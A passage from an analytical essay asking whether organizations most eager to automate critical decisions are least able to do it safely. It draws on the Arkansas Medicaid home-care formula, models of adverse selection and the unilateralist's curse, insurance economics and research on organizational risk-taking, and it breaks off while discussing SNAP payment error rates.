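# Are the organizations most eager to automate critical decisions the least able to do it safely?

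## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Public agencies, hospitals, companies and armed forces use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make or guide decisions such as who receives a benefit, which patient a doctor sees first, or when a car brakes. They differ widely in how soon they start and how much they leave to the software. One worry in AI governance is that the organizations most eager to automate are the least able to do it safely, because an organization short of staff and money has a strong reason to automate and few people to check the result. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho describes understaffed American state agencies that are experimenting with AI to administer benefits, one of which claimed to have cleared a massive backlog in a month. The opposite pattern is just as easy to imagine, because a complicated system takes money and skill to introduce,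 and organizations that have both may move first.

Two terms from the economics of insurance describe these possibilities: *adverse selection*, when less able organizations make up a larger share of adopters than of all organizations, and *advantageous selection*, when more able organizations do.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2013, a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and set the weekly hours of help, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state. The state then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 items, but the nurse still set the hours. In January 2016, the state replaced the nurse's judgment with a formula that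 used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The formula was a flowchart of about 20 printed pages, far simpler than most of what people now call AI.

A state review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32. State officials replied that many other people had gained hours, but they gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses. The plaintiffs in a later state lawsuit alleged an average loss of 43 percent, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. These plaintiffs had profound disabilities and had gone to a lawyer, so their average is weak evidence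 about the program as a whole.

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who brought the cases, later said in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the agency had not projected the cuts. He also said that for more than a year and a half it had nobody on staff who could explain how the formula worked. This is the account of one side's lawyer, not a court's finding, but it agrees with testimony that Legal Aid of Arkansas reported at the time. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff said under oath that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

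The first error was discovered by accident, at a federal trial in October 2016. De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the formula, to work out which group one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the state's software had been running the wrong calculation. The software company had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries, although he told Lecher that it was not an "error". New York used the same version. The company admitted a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

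The courts stopped the formula on procedural grounds, and neither judge ruled that it allocated care badly. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, the state lost because it had not properly explained the cut to Jacobs, but defeated her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state judge barred the formula in May 2018 because the public notice of the new rule had not adequately described the change.

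### What safe use requires

A *critical decision* is one in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or life. Deciding how many hours of home care a person receives is an example. The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) quotes the Arkansas Supreme Court's finding that people who lost hours had missed treatments, faced a higher risk of falling and become sicker. The *deployer* is the organization that uses a system in its own decisions, which in Arkansas was the Department of Human Services. The *vendor* is the company that builds or supplies the system.

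*Safe-use capacity* is a deployer's ability to test a system on the deployer's own cases, monitor it, correct its errors and switch it off. All of this requires someone who understands the system. Arkansas fell short in nearly every respect. Running the formula on existing files before launch would have shown how many people stood to lose hours. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) summarizes a workshop where experts thought that an early test of the outputs could have limited some of the damage in cases of this kind. After launch, the department did not regularly count the people whose hours it had cut. It had also lost the data it had used to set the hours for each group.

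Appeals did little to make up for this. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. An appeal can correct a coding mistake only if the claimant or the hearing officer can see it, and here the department had missed it. Officials nonetheless discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cerebral palsy error, before one official argued for compensation.

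The department also had no fallback. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted an email in which a federal Medicaid official told the state it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion, because the federal government had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve a "subjective" one. An organization's ability to switch off an automated system can therefore depend on its regulator as well as its own planning.

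Missouri handled a similar change differently. In 2018 its Medicaid agency published a draft of a new eligibility algorithm for home care, and legal advocates, care providers and the research group Upturn audited it before it took effect. They projected that more than half of current recipients would lose their benefits. The final version removed far fewer people, according to Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*. The three work at Upturn and are describing their own organization's success, but the case still suggests that outsiders can provide some of the capacity an agency needs to automate safely, if it lets them examine the system early enough.

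An organization may also have the capacity to automate safely but be unwilling to use it. Fries says he advises every government that adopts his system to phase in the changes and to leave people some room to adjust the results. He told Lecher that Arkansas did not listen. A bigger technical staff might not have changed that.

### Degrees of automation and measures of eagerness

Software can take over some or all of a decision. In home care, a *flagging* system would mark files in which the hours set by a nurse looked unusual and leave the decision to the nurse. A *recommending* system would propose a number of hours that the nurse could change. A system that *decides with review* would set the number itself, but a person would examine each case before the number took effect. A system that *decides alone* would put its number into effect without anyone examining the case first. Arkansas's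 system decided alone in 2016, because the nurse who visited the home collected the answers but had no say over the result. According to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), the system that replaced the formula gave nurses back a modest amount of discretion.

A tool that officially only makes recommendations may in practice make the decisions alone. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program told the workshop behind that report that case managers give a tool's output more weight than the individual's needs. Testing for this means counting how often people change the tool's output and checking whether their changes are right.

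*Eagerness* means how early, how widely and with how little human review an organization automates, relative to the evidence it has. That definition contains three measures:

- the date of adoption;
- the breadth of use, meaning the share of decisions or people that the system covers;
- the autonomy that the organization grants the system, set against the evidence that the system works on its own cases.

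By the last measure, an organization that lets a system decide alone after years of good local results is less eager than one that does so based on a vendor's brochure.

A deployer can be eager by one measure and cautious by another. Arkansas was not early, since Fries had been developing such tools since the 1980s and other states already used them. But it was very eager in breadth and autonomy, because it applied the formula to a program of about 8,000 people and removed the nurses' discretion at the same time. Nebraska came later still, launching an assessment tool from the same family in July 2025. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026) announced a tender for an independent evaluation only after families and advocates had complained. The department says that more than 80 percent of funding levels stayed the same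 or rose. Nearly 900 people had their funding cut, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), which summarizes reporting by NBC News. A study that ranked deployers by date would class Nebraska as cautious. It would class a hospital as eager for buying a diagnostic system before anyone else, even if the hospital spent the first year only comparing the system's output with its doctors' decisions and did not let it influence them.

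### Three claims that people run together

The statement that eager organizations are the least able can mean at least three things:

1. Adopters are on average less able than non-adopters.
2. Adopters are more tolerant of risk than non-adopters.
3. Harmful adoptions come mainly from less able adopters.

The first claim is adverse selection. The second is about attitude, and it could be true even if adopters and non-adopters were equally skilled. An organization may know that a system is unreliable and use it anyway because the damage will fall on others, which economists call an *external harm*. Oregon may be an example. A lawsuit there revealed that the state had built a 30 percent cut in everyone's hours into its assessment tool, and Richardson and colleagues report some evidence that officials knew the tool was flawed but used it under political pressure to save money. More capable analysts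 would have done little to prevent that.

The third claim is about where the harm comes from, and it can be true even if the first is false. The following invented numbers describe 200 organizations, half more able to automate safely and half less able.

| | More able | Less able |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 100 | 100 |
| Do not adopt | 40 | 60 |
| Adopt | 60 | 40 |
| Adoptions that cause serious harm | 3 (5%) | 12 (30%) |

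More able organizations make up 60 percent of the adopters and only 40 percent of the non-adopters, so selection is advantageous and the first claim is false. Yet less able organizations account for 12 of the 15 harmful adoptions, or 80 percent. In general, less able adopters cause most of the harmful adoptions whenever *s* × *h*<sub>L</sub> is greater than (1 − *s*) × *h*<sub>M</sub>, where *s* is the share of adopters that are less able, and *h*<sub>L</sub> and *h*<sub>M</sub> are the rates of harm among less able and more able adopters. With *s* at 0.4, as in the table, *h*<sub>L</sub> only has to be more than 1.5 times *h*<sub>M</sub>.

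The answer also depends on whether we count harmful adoptions or people harmed. Suppose the more able organizations are large, so each of their three failures harms 10,000 people, while each of the twelve failures among the less able organizations harms 1,000. The less able organizations still cause most of the harmful adoptions, but the more able ones harm more people, 30,000 compared with 12,000.

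### What a test needs

To test the first claim, a researcher needs to measure an organization's ability before it adopts a system, because adoption changes that ability. An agency may hire analysts because it has bought a system, or lose experienced nurses because it no longer needs their judgment. Measuring ability after a scandal is worse, since almost any organization looks incompetent once a court has examined its mistakes. Earlier audit results, staffing, and the organization's record of testing other software are better measures. Conduct, such as whether a hospital tested its system, reflects willingness as well as ability.

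The researcher also needs a comparison group of agencies that did not automate. The testimony from Arkansas reflects very badly on the agency there, but it cannot show that the agency was weaker than those that kept relying on nurses. Directors of those agencies might have been just as unable to explain such a formula, and nobody had a reason to ask them.

Testing the third claim requires outcomes for adopters of differing ability. Judging whether adoption did harm also requires outcomes for non-adopters, measured the same way, including the *baseline error*, the error rate of the human process that the system replaces. Arkansas defended its formula by saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favoritism, and beneficiaries answered that the state had no evidence of this. The measure must also separate mistakes from policy choices. Fries told The Guardian that his system divides whatever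 budget a state provides and does not calculate how much care people need. Some of the hours lost in Arkansas therefore followed from the state's choice of how many hours to give each group, and only those lost to mistakes, such as the cerebral palsy coding, count against the state's ability. Even with all these data, budget cuts could push an agency to automate and worsen its service at the same time, so comparing changes over time is safer than comparing agencies at a single point.

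Court records lack the cases needed to test this claim. Esra Gules-Guctas of Ohio State University analyzed 71 court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits, and traced many of the errors to flawed data and to faulty translation of legal rules into code. The study is good evidence of how such systems fail, but it covers only agencies that adopted a system and ended up in court. It leaves out agencies that did not adopt one, as well as those whose systems worked without dispute or failed where no lawyer was available.

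Surveys of American hospitals come closest to the right design because they record both whether each hospital uses predictive models and whether it checks them on its own patients. They do not track what happens to those patients, however. Surveys of firms include those that don't use AI and often record size and past performance, but most of the AI uses they count do not involve critical decisions. Public inquiries reconstruct a deployer's capacity in far more detail than any survey can, but almost only for systems that failed.

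## When the choice to adopt favours the less able

An organization that is bad at judging software is more likely to buy software that does not work. Adverse selection can therefore arise even if weak organizations are no keener on automation than strong ones. A simple model shows when this happens and when the opposite happens. The numbers in the model and in the later worked examples are invented, so they illustrate how a mechanism works but do not measure how common it is.

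Let *V* be the true value of a system to the organization considering it. *V* is positive if the system would improve on the way the organization decides now, and negative if it would make things worse. The organization does not know *V*, so it relies on an estimate, *V* + *e*, where *e* is its error, and adopts the system if the estimate is above zero. A polished demonstration might raise *e*, and a director's dislike of computers might lower it. Assume for now that every organization means well and counts harm to other people in full.

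### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies this model to situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects them all. Each acts for the common good but relies on its own judgment, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

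Suppose *V* is −1, no organization is selfish, and *e* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so errors are as likely to be too low as too high and about two thirds lie between −1 and +1. An organization adopts only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16 percent. If ten organizations judge independently, the probability that at least one adopts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 percent. Those that adopt overestimate the value by about 1.5 on average, so they typically believe the system is worth about +0.5.

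Organizations that decline to adopt instead underestimate the value by about 0.3 on average. Similarly, Spinnewijn (2017) explains in *Heterogeneity, Demand for Insurance, and Adverse Selection* that when people differ in how badly they misjudge insurance, buyers tend to be willing to pay too much for it and non-buyers too little.

The 82 percent figure matters less for most critical decisions than it does in the rabbit example, because a hospital that installs a bad diagnostic system harms its own patients but not those of the hospitals that declined. On average, 1.6 of the ten hospitals adopt, so most choose correctly, although at least one failure is likely. The figure also depends on the hospitals making independent errors. If all ten relied on the same sales brochure and made the same error, the probability that any of them adopted would fall to 16 percent, but if one adopted, all ten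 would.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that actors in this position should require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before they act. In one version of their model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two actors to 1 with four. Bidders at an auction have a similar reason to bid less than they think an item is worth, since the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. The same problem affects public tenders.

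### Good judges and poor judges

Every organization in the example judges equally well, so the curse by itself does not favour the less able. Now suppose that half are good judges, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are poor judges, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Such a difference can come from *local evaluation*, which means testing a system on the deployer's own data and population. A hospital that has run a system on thousands of its own past scans knows much more about *V* than one that has only read the vendor's results.

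| True value of the system | Good judges that adopt | Poor judges that adopt | Larger group among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for everyone | 2% | 31% | Poor judges (93%) |
| +1 for everyone | 98% | 69% | Good judges (59%) |
| +1 for good judges, −1 for poor judges | 98% | 31% | Good judges (76%) |

If the system is bad for everyone, a good judge adopts it only after an unusually large error, while a poor judge adopts it after an ordinary one, so selection is strongly adverse. If the system is good for everyone, almost a third of poor judges turn it down because of the same unreliable judgment, and selection becomes mildly advantageous. Selection changes from adverse to advantageous at a value of zero, where half of each group adopts.

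Adoption can favour poor judges more strongly than it can favour good ones. When the system is good for everyone, at least half of the poor judges adopt it, so good judges can never make up more than two thirds of adopters. When it is bad for everyone, the share of poor judges among adopters approaches 100 percent as the system gets worse.

In the last row of the table, the value depends on who uses the system. Bostrom and his co-authors assume it doesn't, which is reasonable for releasing rabbits but not for running software. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on why companies struggle to get value from AI, draws on an older theory of technology adoption that a superior technology does worse in an unprepared organization than an inferior one does in an organization that is ready for it. If that is right, a system can be worth +1 to a hospital that monitors it and −1 to one that does not.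 In that case, three quarters of the adopters are good judges, but all the harmful adoptions are made by poor judges.

Whether the choice to adopt favours the less able therefore depends on whether the technology is ready for the organization, which can change as the technology matures. Suppose a system is worth −1 to every organization this year and +1 next year, and each organization misjudges that value by the same amount in both years. Poor judges make up 93 percent of this year's adopters, but good judges make up 71 percent of those that join next year. Researchers who studied only this year's adopters would reach the opposite conclusion from those who studied only next year's.

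### When poor judges know their limits

So far, poor judges have taken their own estimates at face value. Suppose instead that every organization knows how unreliable its estimates are, and also knows that systems on the market are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If each weighs its estimate accordingly, a good judge should adopt if its estimate is above 0.25, but a poor judge should wait for an estimate above 4, because a moderately good result is more likely to come from its own error than from a good system.

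With these thresholds, only 0.6 percent of each group adopts a system worth −1, and the adverse selection disappears. But this caution also makes poor judges miss nearly all the systems that would help them. If the system is worth +1, only 7 percent of poor judges adopt it, compared with 93 percent of good judges. In this model, poor judgment produces adverse selection only when organizations don't know their judgment is poor. That seems a realistic worry, since an organization that has never tested software on its own cases has had little chance to find out how wrong its estimates are.

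An organization can also run a pilot before it commits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can wait, pilot or deploy fully, and cites research in which firms more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular assistant appeared in late 2022. Those researchers interpreted the cuts partly as a decision to wait until the uncertainty cleared. In the example above, a pilot that halved a poor judge's typical error would reduce its chance of adopting a system worth −1 from 31 percent to 16 percent. But a pilot only helps an organization that can measure the results, and that ability is part of safe-use capacity.

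Organizations that are good at judging AI systems lose that advantage if the same evidence misleads everyone. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how benchmarks, the standard tests on which vendors report their systems' scores, could have this effect. It models a system that is reliable near what it knows and unreliable in the gaps between. A benchmark that gives each gap equal weight understates how unreliable the system is in use, because real tasks fall more often into the wide gaps. If the gaps are randomly spaced, an organization that relies on the benchmark adopts the system once the score reaches 1, but workers who don't check its output benefit only if the score is at least 2.

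If such a benchmark raised every organization's estimate of a system worth −1 by 1.5, about 84 percent of the good judges would adopt the system, compared with 60 percent of the poor ones, because the good judges would follow the misleading evidence more consistently. Local evaluation helps here only if it replaces the vendor's evidence instead of refining it.

### When the harm falls on others

Now suppose that organizations judge perfectly but don't count all the harm they cause. A system saves its deployer 10 per case and causes 25 of harm to the people it makes decisions about, so society loses 15 per case. A deployer that bears all the harm declines the system, but one that bears a fifth of it, through lawsuits and bad publicity, loses only 5 of the 10 it saves and adopts. Adopting benefits any deployer that bears less than 40 percent of the harm, since 40 percent of 25 is the 10 it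 saves.

This process selects organizations for their insulation from harm rather than for incompetence, so they may have excellent analysts who know exactly what the system does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the defendants than the buyers of the tool. The distinction also appears in a footnote to an earlier draft of the curse paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*. According to the footnote, selfish actors may go wrong because their interests differ from the common good or because they overestimate what they stand to gain. Better testing would help only with the overestimation.

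However, an organization insulated from the harm it causes can look just like an incompetent one. Suppose that careful testing costs 5 per case and reduces the harm from 25 to 4. A deployer that bears all the harm tests the system and adopts it, for a gain of 1 per case. A deployer that bears a fifth of the harm gains 4.2 if it tests and 5 if it doesn't, so it skips the test. An inspector who found that it had never tested its system might blame a lack of skill. But training its staff wouldn't change its decision, while making it liable for more of the harm could.

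Weak organizations that do bear their own losses have a reason to hold back. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that gives an AI system access to its data and the power to act, which makes any security breach more damaging. The firm's profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

where *α* is how widely the firm deploys the system, *d* is what it spends on security, *θ* is the system's capability and *μ* is the firm's readiness to make use of it. The third term is the expected loss from breaches. In that term, *λ* measures how much damage a breach does, and it is lower in firms with good controls over what the system can reach. If *λθ* is at least 1, the most profitable level of deployment works out as *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

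When readiness is 3 and the system's capability doubles from 1 to 2, a well-controlled firm (*λ* = 1) expands deployment from 3.00 to 3.17. A poorly controlled firm (*λ* = 2) cuts it from 2.17 to 2.00, because the extra damage it risks outweighs the extra output. Choi calls this a "deployment paradox", and it makes advantageous selection more likely. But if half the damage falls on customers, the poorly controlled firm behaves as if *λ* were 1 and also deploys at 3.17. Choi's model of security breaches assumes that firms give more capable systems more access. Where a firm can limit that access, the paradox weakens or disappears.

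Harm that falls on others can also affect which parts of the economy automate first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous, in which case some sectors would be unable to go back to the old one. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually while learning about it. Firms may adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and the first sectors to adopt it need not be the ones where society has least to lose. Organizations face more pressure to move quickly when they fear that a rival will adopt first.

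### Weak organizations may have the most to gain

A system that makes many mistakes can still improve on an organization that makes more, so *V* has to be measured against the baseline error. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise subtract what the old technology would have produced when they count a sector's gain from a new one.

A strong benefit agency might decide 5 percent of its cases wrongly and a weak one 25 percent. With a new automated system, the error rate would be 10 percent at the strong agency and 15 percent at the weak one, where staff catch fewer of the system's mistakes. The weak agency would use the system less well, but its error rate would fall by 10 percentage points, while the strong agency's would rise by 5.

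Suppose a system is worth +1 to poor judges and −1 to good ones. About 69 percent of the poor judges adopt it and 2 percent of the good ones do, so poor judges make up 97 percent of adopters, an extreme case of adverse selection. Yet every poor judge who adopts the system benefits, and it harms only the few good judges who adopt it. Evidence that most adopters are weak organizations therefore doesn't show harm unless someone has also compared their decisions before and after adoption.

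This argument calls for caution because an error rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are or whom they affect. Caseworkers tend to make different mistakes in different cases, while a fault in a formula affects everyone with the same condition, as the mistake in coding cerebral palsy did in Arkansas. The weak agency also has other options. If two extra caseworkers could cut its errors to 12 percent for the same money, buying the system would be the wrong choice, even though the system would make fewer errors than the agency does now.

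The agency may not know its baseline error either. To measure it, experts have to decide a sample of past cases again, and the agencies with the most errors are probably the least able to spare anyone for that. An agency that hasn't measured its error can be right that automation would help, but only by luck.

### What insurance markets show

Economists have studied adverse and advantageous selection in insurance for decades and have found both. In the standard theory of adverse selection, people know more about their own risks than insurers do, so those at high risk buy more cover. But people also differ in how cautious they are. De Meza and Webb (2001) argue in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* that people who tolerate risk take few precautions and are also reluctant to insure. The people who buy insurance may then be lower risk than those who don't.

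Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found both forces in American long-term care insurance. They asked about 5,000 elderly people in 1995 how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years, then followed them until 2000. People who put their chances 10 percentage points higher were about 1 point more likely to hold insurance. They were also 0.4 points more likely to enter a home, even after adjusting for the insurers' own predictions. This pattern points to adverse selection. Yet people with insurance were no more likely to enter a home than people without it. Wealthier and more cautious people bought more insurance and needed less care, which offset the effect of the high-risk buyers.

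The balance varies by type of insurance. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry (2008), in *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets*, report that higher-risk people tend to have more cover in ordinary health insurance and in annuities, which pay an income for life and so cost the insurer more when the buyer lives longer. Most evidence points to advantageous selection or no selection in life insurance, long-term care insurance and Medigap, which is private insurance for costs not covered by Medicare, the American public program for people over 65.

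Caution probably has the opposite effect in automation. Cautious people buy insurance because it protects them, and their caution makes insurance customers safer than average. But a cautious organization may avoid an unproven AI system because it sees the system as the danger. The adopters would then be the organizations that tolerate risk, and they could be more dangerous than average because they would also take fewer precautions after adopting.

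Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, found that people with Medigap insurance had medical costs about $4,000 lower than people without it. Caution explained little of this difference. Cognitive ability explained more, because people with higher ability were both healthier and more likely to buy the insurance. Any trait that makes people more likely to buy insurance and less likely to claim can cause advantageous selection. An experienced technical team could have the same effect on AI adoption if it makes an organization more likely to adopt a system and less likely to cause harm with it.

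The Medigap study also shows that the difference between adopters and non-adopters can reverse depending on who is compared. People with Medigap cost about $4,000 less than those without it overall, but about $2,000 more among people in equally good health. Similarly, a study that compared only hospitals with similar technical staff could find that the worse-run ones adopt more AI, even if adopters as a whole are better run.

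Insurance economists now have a cleaner test, described in *Empirical analyses of selection and welfare in insurance markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2023). They change the price at random and see who joins when it falls. In rural Pakistan, researchers offered hospital insurance at four randomly chosen prices, and the people who joined only at the lower prices had lower expected costs, a sign of adverse selection. A funder could run a similar test for AI by measuring how able each agency was, then offering agencies random discounts on a system. Selection would be adverse if the agencies that adopted only with a discount were more able than those willing to pay full price.

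The comparison with insurance is imperfect because adverse selection in insurance comes from buyers who know something about themselves that the seller does not, whereas in the model of good and poor judges it comes from buyers who know too little. An insurer also has reason to screen applicants because it loses money on high-risk customers, while a software vendor usually gets paid whether or not the deployer uses the system well.

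### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, challenges the idea that acting on one's own judgment produces so many mistakes. It points out that history celebrates many people who did so, such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It mainly argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold people back. A further rule against acting alone would, in its view, slow progress in most areas, and where special caution is needed, critics should point to the specific harm they fear.

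Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their advice throughout history would have done more good than harm. In the 2013 draft, they admit that the advice seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority that has since weakened. The draft adds that humanity may have been lucky. A long run of good results would normally count against luck, but not if they all depended on a single bet that science would be beneficial.

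In the model, the objection amounts to the claim that *V* was positive for most of the things people have tried on their own. That may be true, and it would make adverse selection less common. But it does not change what happens when *V* is negative, so it cannot settle whether adverse selection occurs with a particular system. The essay's heroes also differ from deployers in who bore the risk. Tubman risked her own life and freedom, while an agency that automates home care risks its clients' health.

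Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs are usually wrong about their ideas, yet society gains from letting them try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of very large disasters.

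On this view, the danger from an overconfident deployer depends largely on what happens after it decides to adopt a system. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug. The Arkansas formula went into use without a comparable trial, and appeals did little to catch its mistakes.

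## Poor results and budget pressure as reasons to automate

Bad results and tight budgets may push organizations to automate. If they do, many adopters will have been struggling before they automated, even if nobody misjudges the software or ignores the harm it does to others. But struggling organizations are also short of money and attention, which could stop them from changing anything. Management researchers have argued since the 1980s about which effect is stronger.

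### Risk-taking and paralysis

Richard Cyert and James March described the first effect in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers compare their results with an *aspiration level*, the result they regard as good enough, rather than looking for the best possible result. This level usually comes from the organization's own past or from its peers. Managers leave things mostly as they are until results fall below it, then search for a remedy and become more willing to accept a risky one.

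Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made the opposite prediction in 1981. Their theory of *threat-rigidity* holds that people who feel threatened become anxious, take in less information and consider fewer options, so a failing organization would stop changing when it most needs to.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies in which results below the aspiration level had changed how much risk firms took. Firms took more risk in four of them and less in two. To explain the disagreement, Audia and Greve used an idea from March and Zur Shapira, who had noticed that managers sometimes watch the aspiration level and sometimes the *survival point*, where performance is so bad that the organization fails. Managers take more risk when they are trying to close the gap to the aspiration level, but less when they are watching the survival point and see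 failure getting closer. Large firms can survive years of losses, so Audia and Greve expected them to take more risk and small firms to take less.

Audia and Greve tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. The risky decision was expanding a shipyard, since demand for ships swings widely and a firm can't easily get rid of specialized machinery. After years that were poor by their own past standards, small firms cut back, while large firms either expanded or showed no clear response, depending on the measure of profit. When return on equity was 10 percentage points below the aspiration level, the paper's estimates imply about 7 percent less machinery at the smallest firm, which had about 540 employees, and about 30 percent more at the largest, which had about 78,000. The response switches from contraction to expansion at roughly 1,600 employees. The difference remained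 after they accounted for cash flow, so a lack of cash doesn't fully explain why small firms cut back. A sample of 11 firms in one industry is a narrow base for a general rule.

The study also estimated how quickly managers revise their standards:

new aspiration level = *α* × old aspiration level + (1 − *α*) × latest result

The best-fitting value of *α* for return on equity was 0.1, which means that a firm that had aspired to a return of 10 percent and then earned 4 percent would lower its aspiration to 4.6 percent. When aspirations adjust this fast, a firm that has done badly for years no longer falls short of its own expectations, so the pressure to change comes from decline and fades if the poor results continue. The average performance of other shipbuilders had no visible effect. A chronically weak organization may therefore feel little pressure to automate until someone outside it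 sets a standard.

Differences in circumstances also seem to explain the disagreement in the wider literature. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies, concludes that most of the conflict disappears once researchers separate the kinds of feedback and action and the conditions under which organizations respond.

Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, distinguish the motive to take risks from the ability to take them. Using experiments and company records, they find that the motive grows as results fall further below the aspiration level, except across a middle range, where it stays flat. Firms with the largest shortfalls have the strongest motive but the least ability to act on it, so firms with moderate shortfalls take the most risk.

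Cheap software could change that pattern. In an invented example, let *s* be an organization's shortfall, from 0 when it meets its target to 1 when it is close to collapse. Suppose its motive for risk equals *s*, its ability to pay for a risky project equals 1 − *s*, and the risk it takes is the product of the two. Risk-taking then peaks at *s* = 0.5. A software subscription costs far less than a shipyard, so suppose ability to pay falls only half as fast, to 1 − *s*/2. Risk-taking then rises until *s* = 1, and the organizations in the worst trouble become the most eager. But the staff who can test and monitor the software cost as much as before, so an organization may be able to afford an AI system but not the staff needed to use it safely.

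Automation can also look safe to a manager who fears a budget deficit. The savings from replacing staff with software appear in this year's accounts, while the errors affect clients and may not be discovered until much later. An organization that avoids other changes could therefore still automate.

### Police departments and CompStat

Unlike shipbuilders, public agencies seldom go out of business, so their managers have less reason to watch a survival point. Pasha (2019), in *Does Substandard Performance Encourage Innovation Adoption?*, tested the theory on the adoption of CompStat by small and midsized American police departments. CompStat is a management system, not AI, in which police commanders meet regularly to review crime statistics and answer for the trends in their areas. New York's police department introduced it in the mid-1990s, and others copied it.

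Pasha followed departments from 2000 to 2013 and recorded when each one adopted the system. The paper's abstract gives the number of departments as 362, while its introduction gives 342. One of its methods, the Cox proportional hazards model, estimates how likely a department that has not yet adopted CompStat is to do so at a given time:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline rate of adoption at time *t*, *x* is how poor the department's earlier results were, and *β* is the strength of their effect. If exp(*β*) were 1.2, for example, each one-unit increase in *x* would raise the adoption rate by 20 percent. The model also includes departments that never adopted CompStat, counting them as having waited at least until the end of the study. These departments give Pasha a comparison group, which court cases and inquiries lack.

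Police departments with worse results on violent crime were more likely to adopt CompStat and to adopt it earlier. Results on property crime had no significant effect. Pasha suggests that organizations respond to the failures that matter most to the people watching them. The violent crime finding conflicts with a common view in innovation research that early adopters are the leaders and top performers in their field.

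The finding supports Cyert and March, but it doesn't show that the less able departments adopted first. A city's violent crime depends on poverty, drug markets and much else that its police don't control, so a skilled department in a violent city would count as a poor performer. CompStat also carries different risks from software that makes decisions about individuals, because it doesn't decide whom to arrest. A department that runs CompStat badly wastes its commanders' time and may push them towards the wrong targets.

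### How food aid came to reward small improvements

In 2025, Congress gave American states a strong financial reason to reduce errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps about 37 million people buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, but until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

A state's *payment error rate* is the money it overpays plus the money it underpays, as a share of all the benefits it pays out. A state that pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little has therefore made $200 of errors. State reviewers measure the rate by checking a sample of cases every month. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the national rate was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion in errors, according to the Department of Agriculture's announcement of the new rates (USDA,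 2026). Most of these errors are honest mistakes by applicants or caseworkers rather than fraud.

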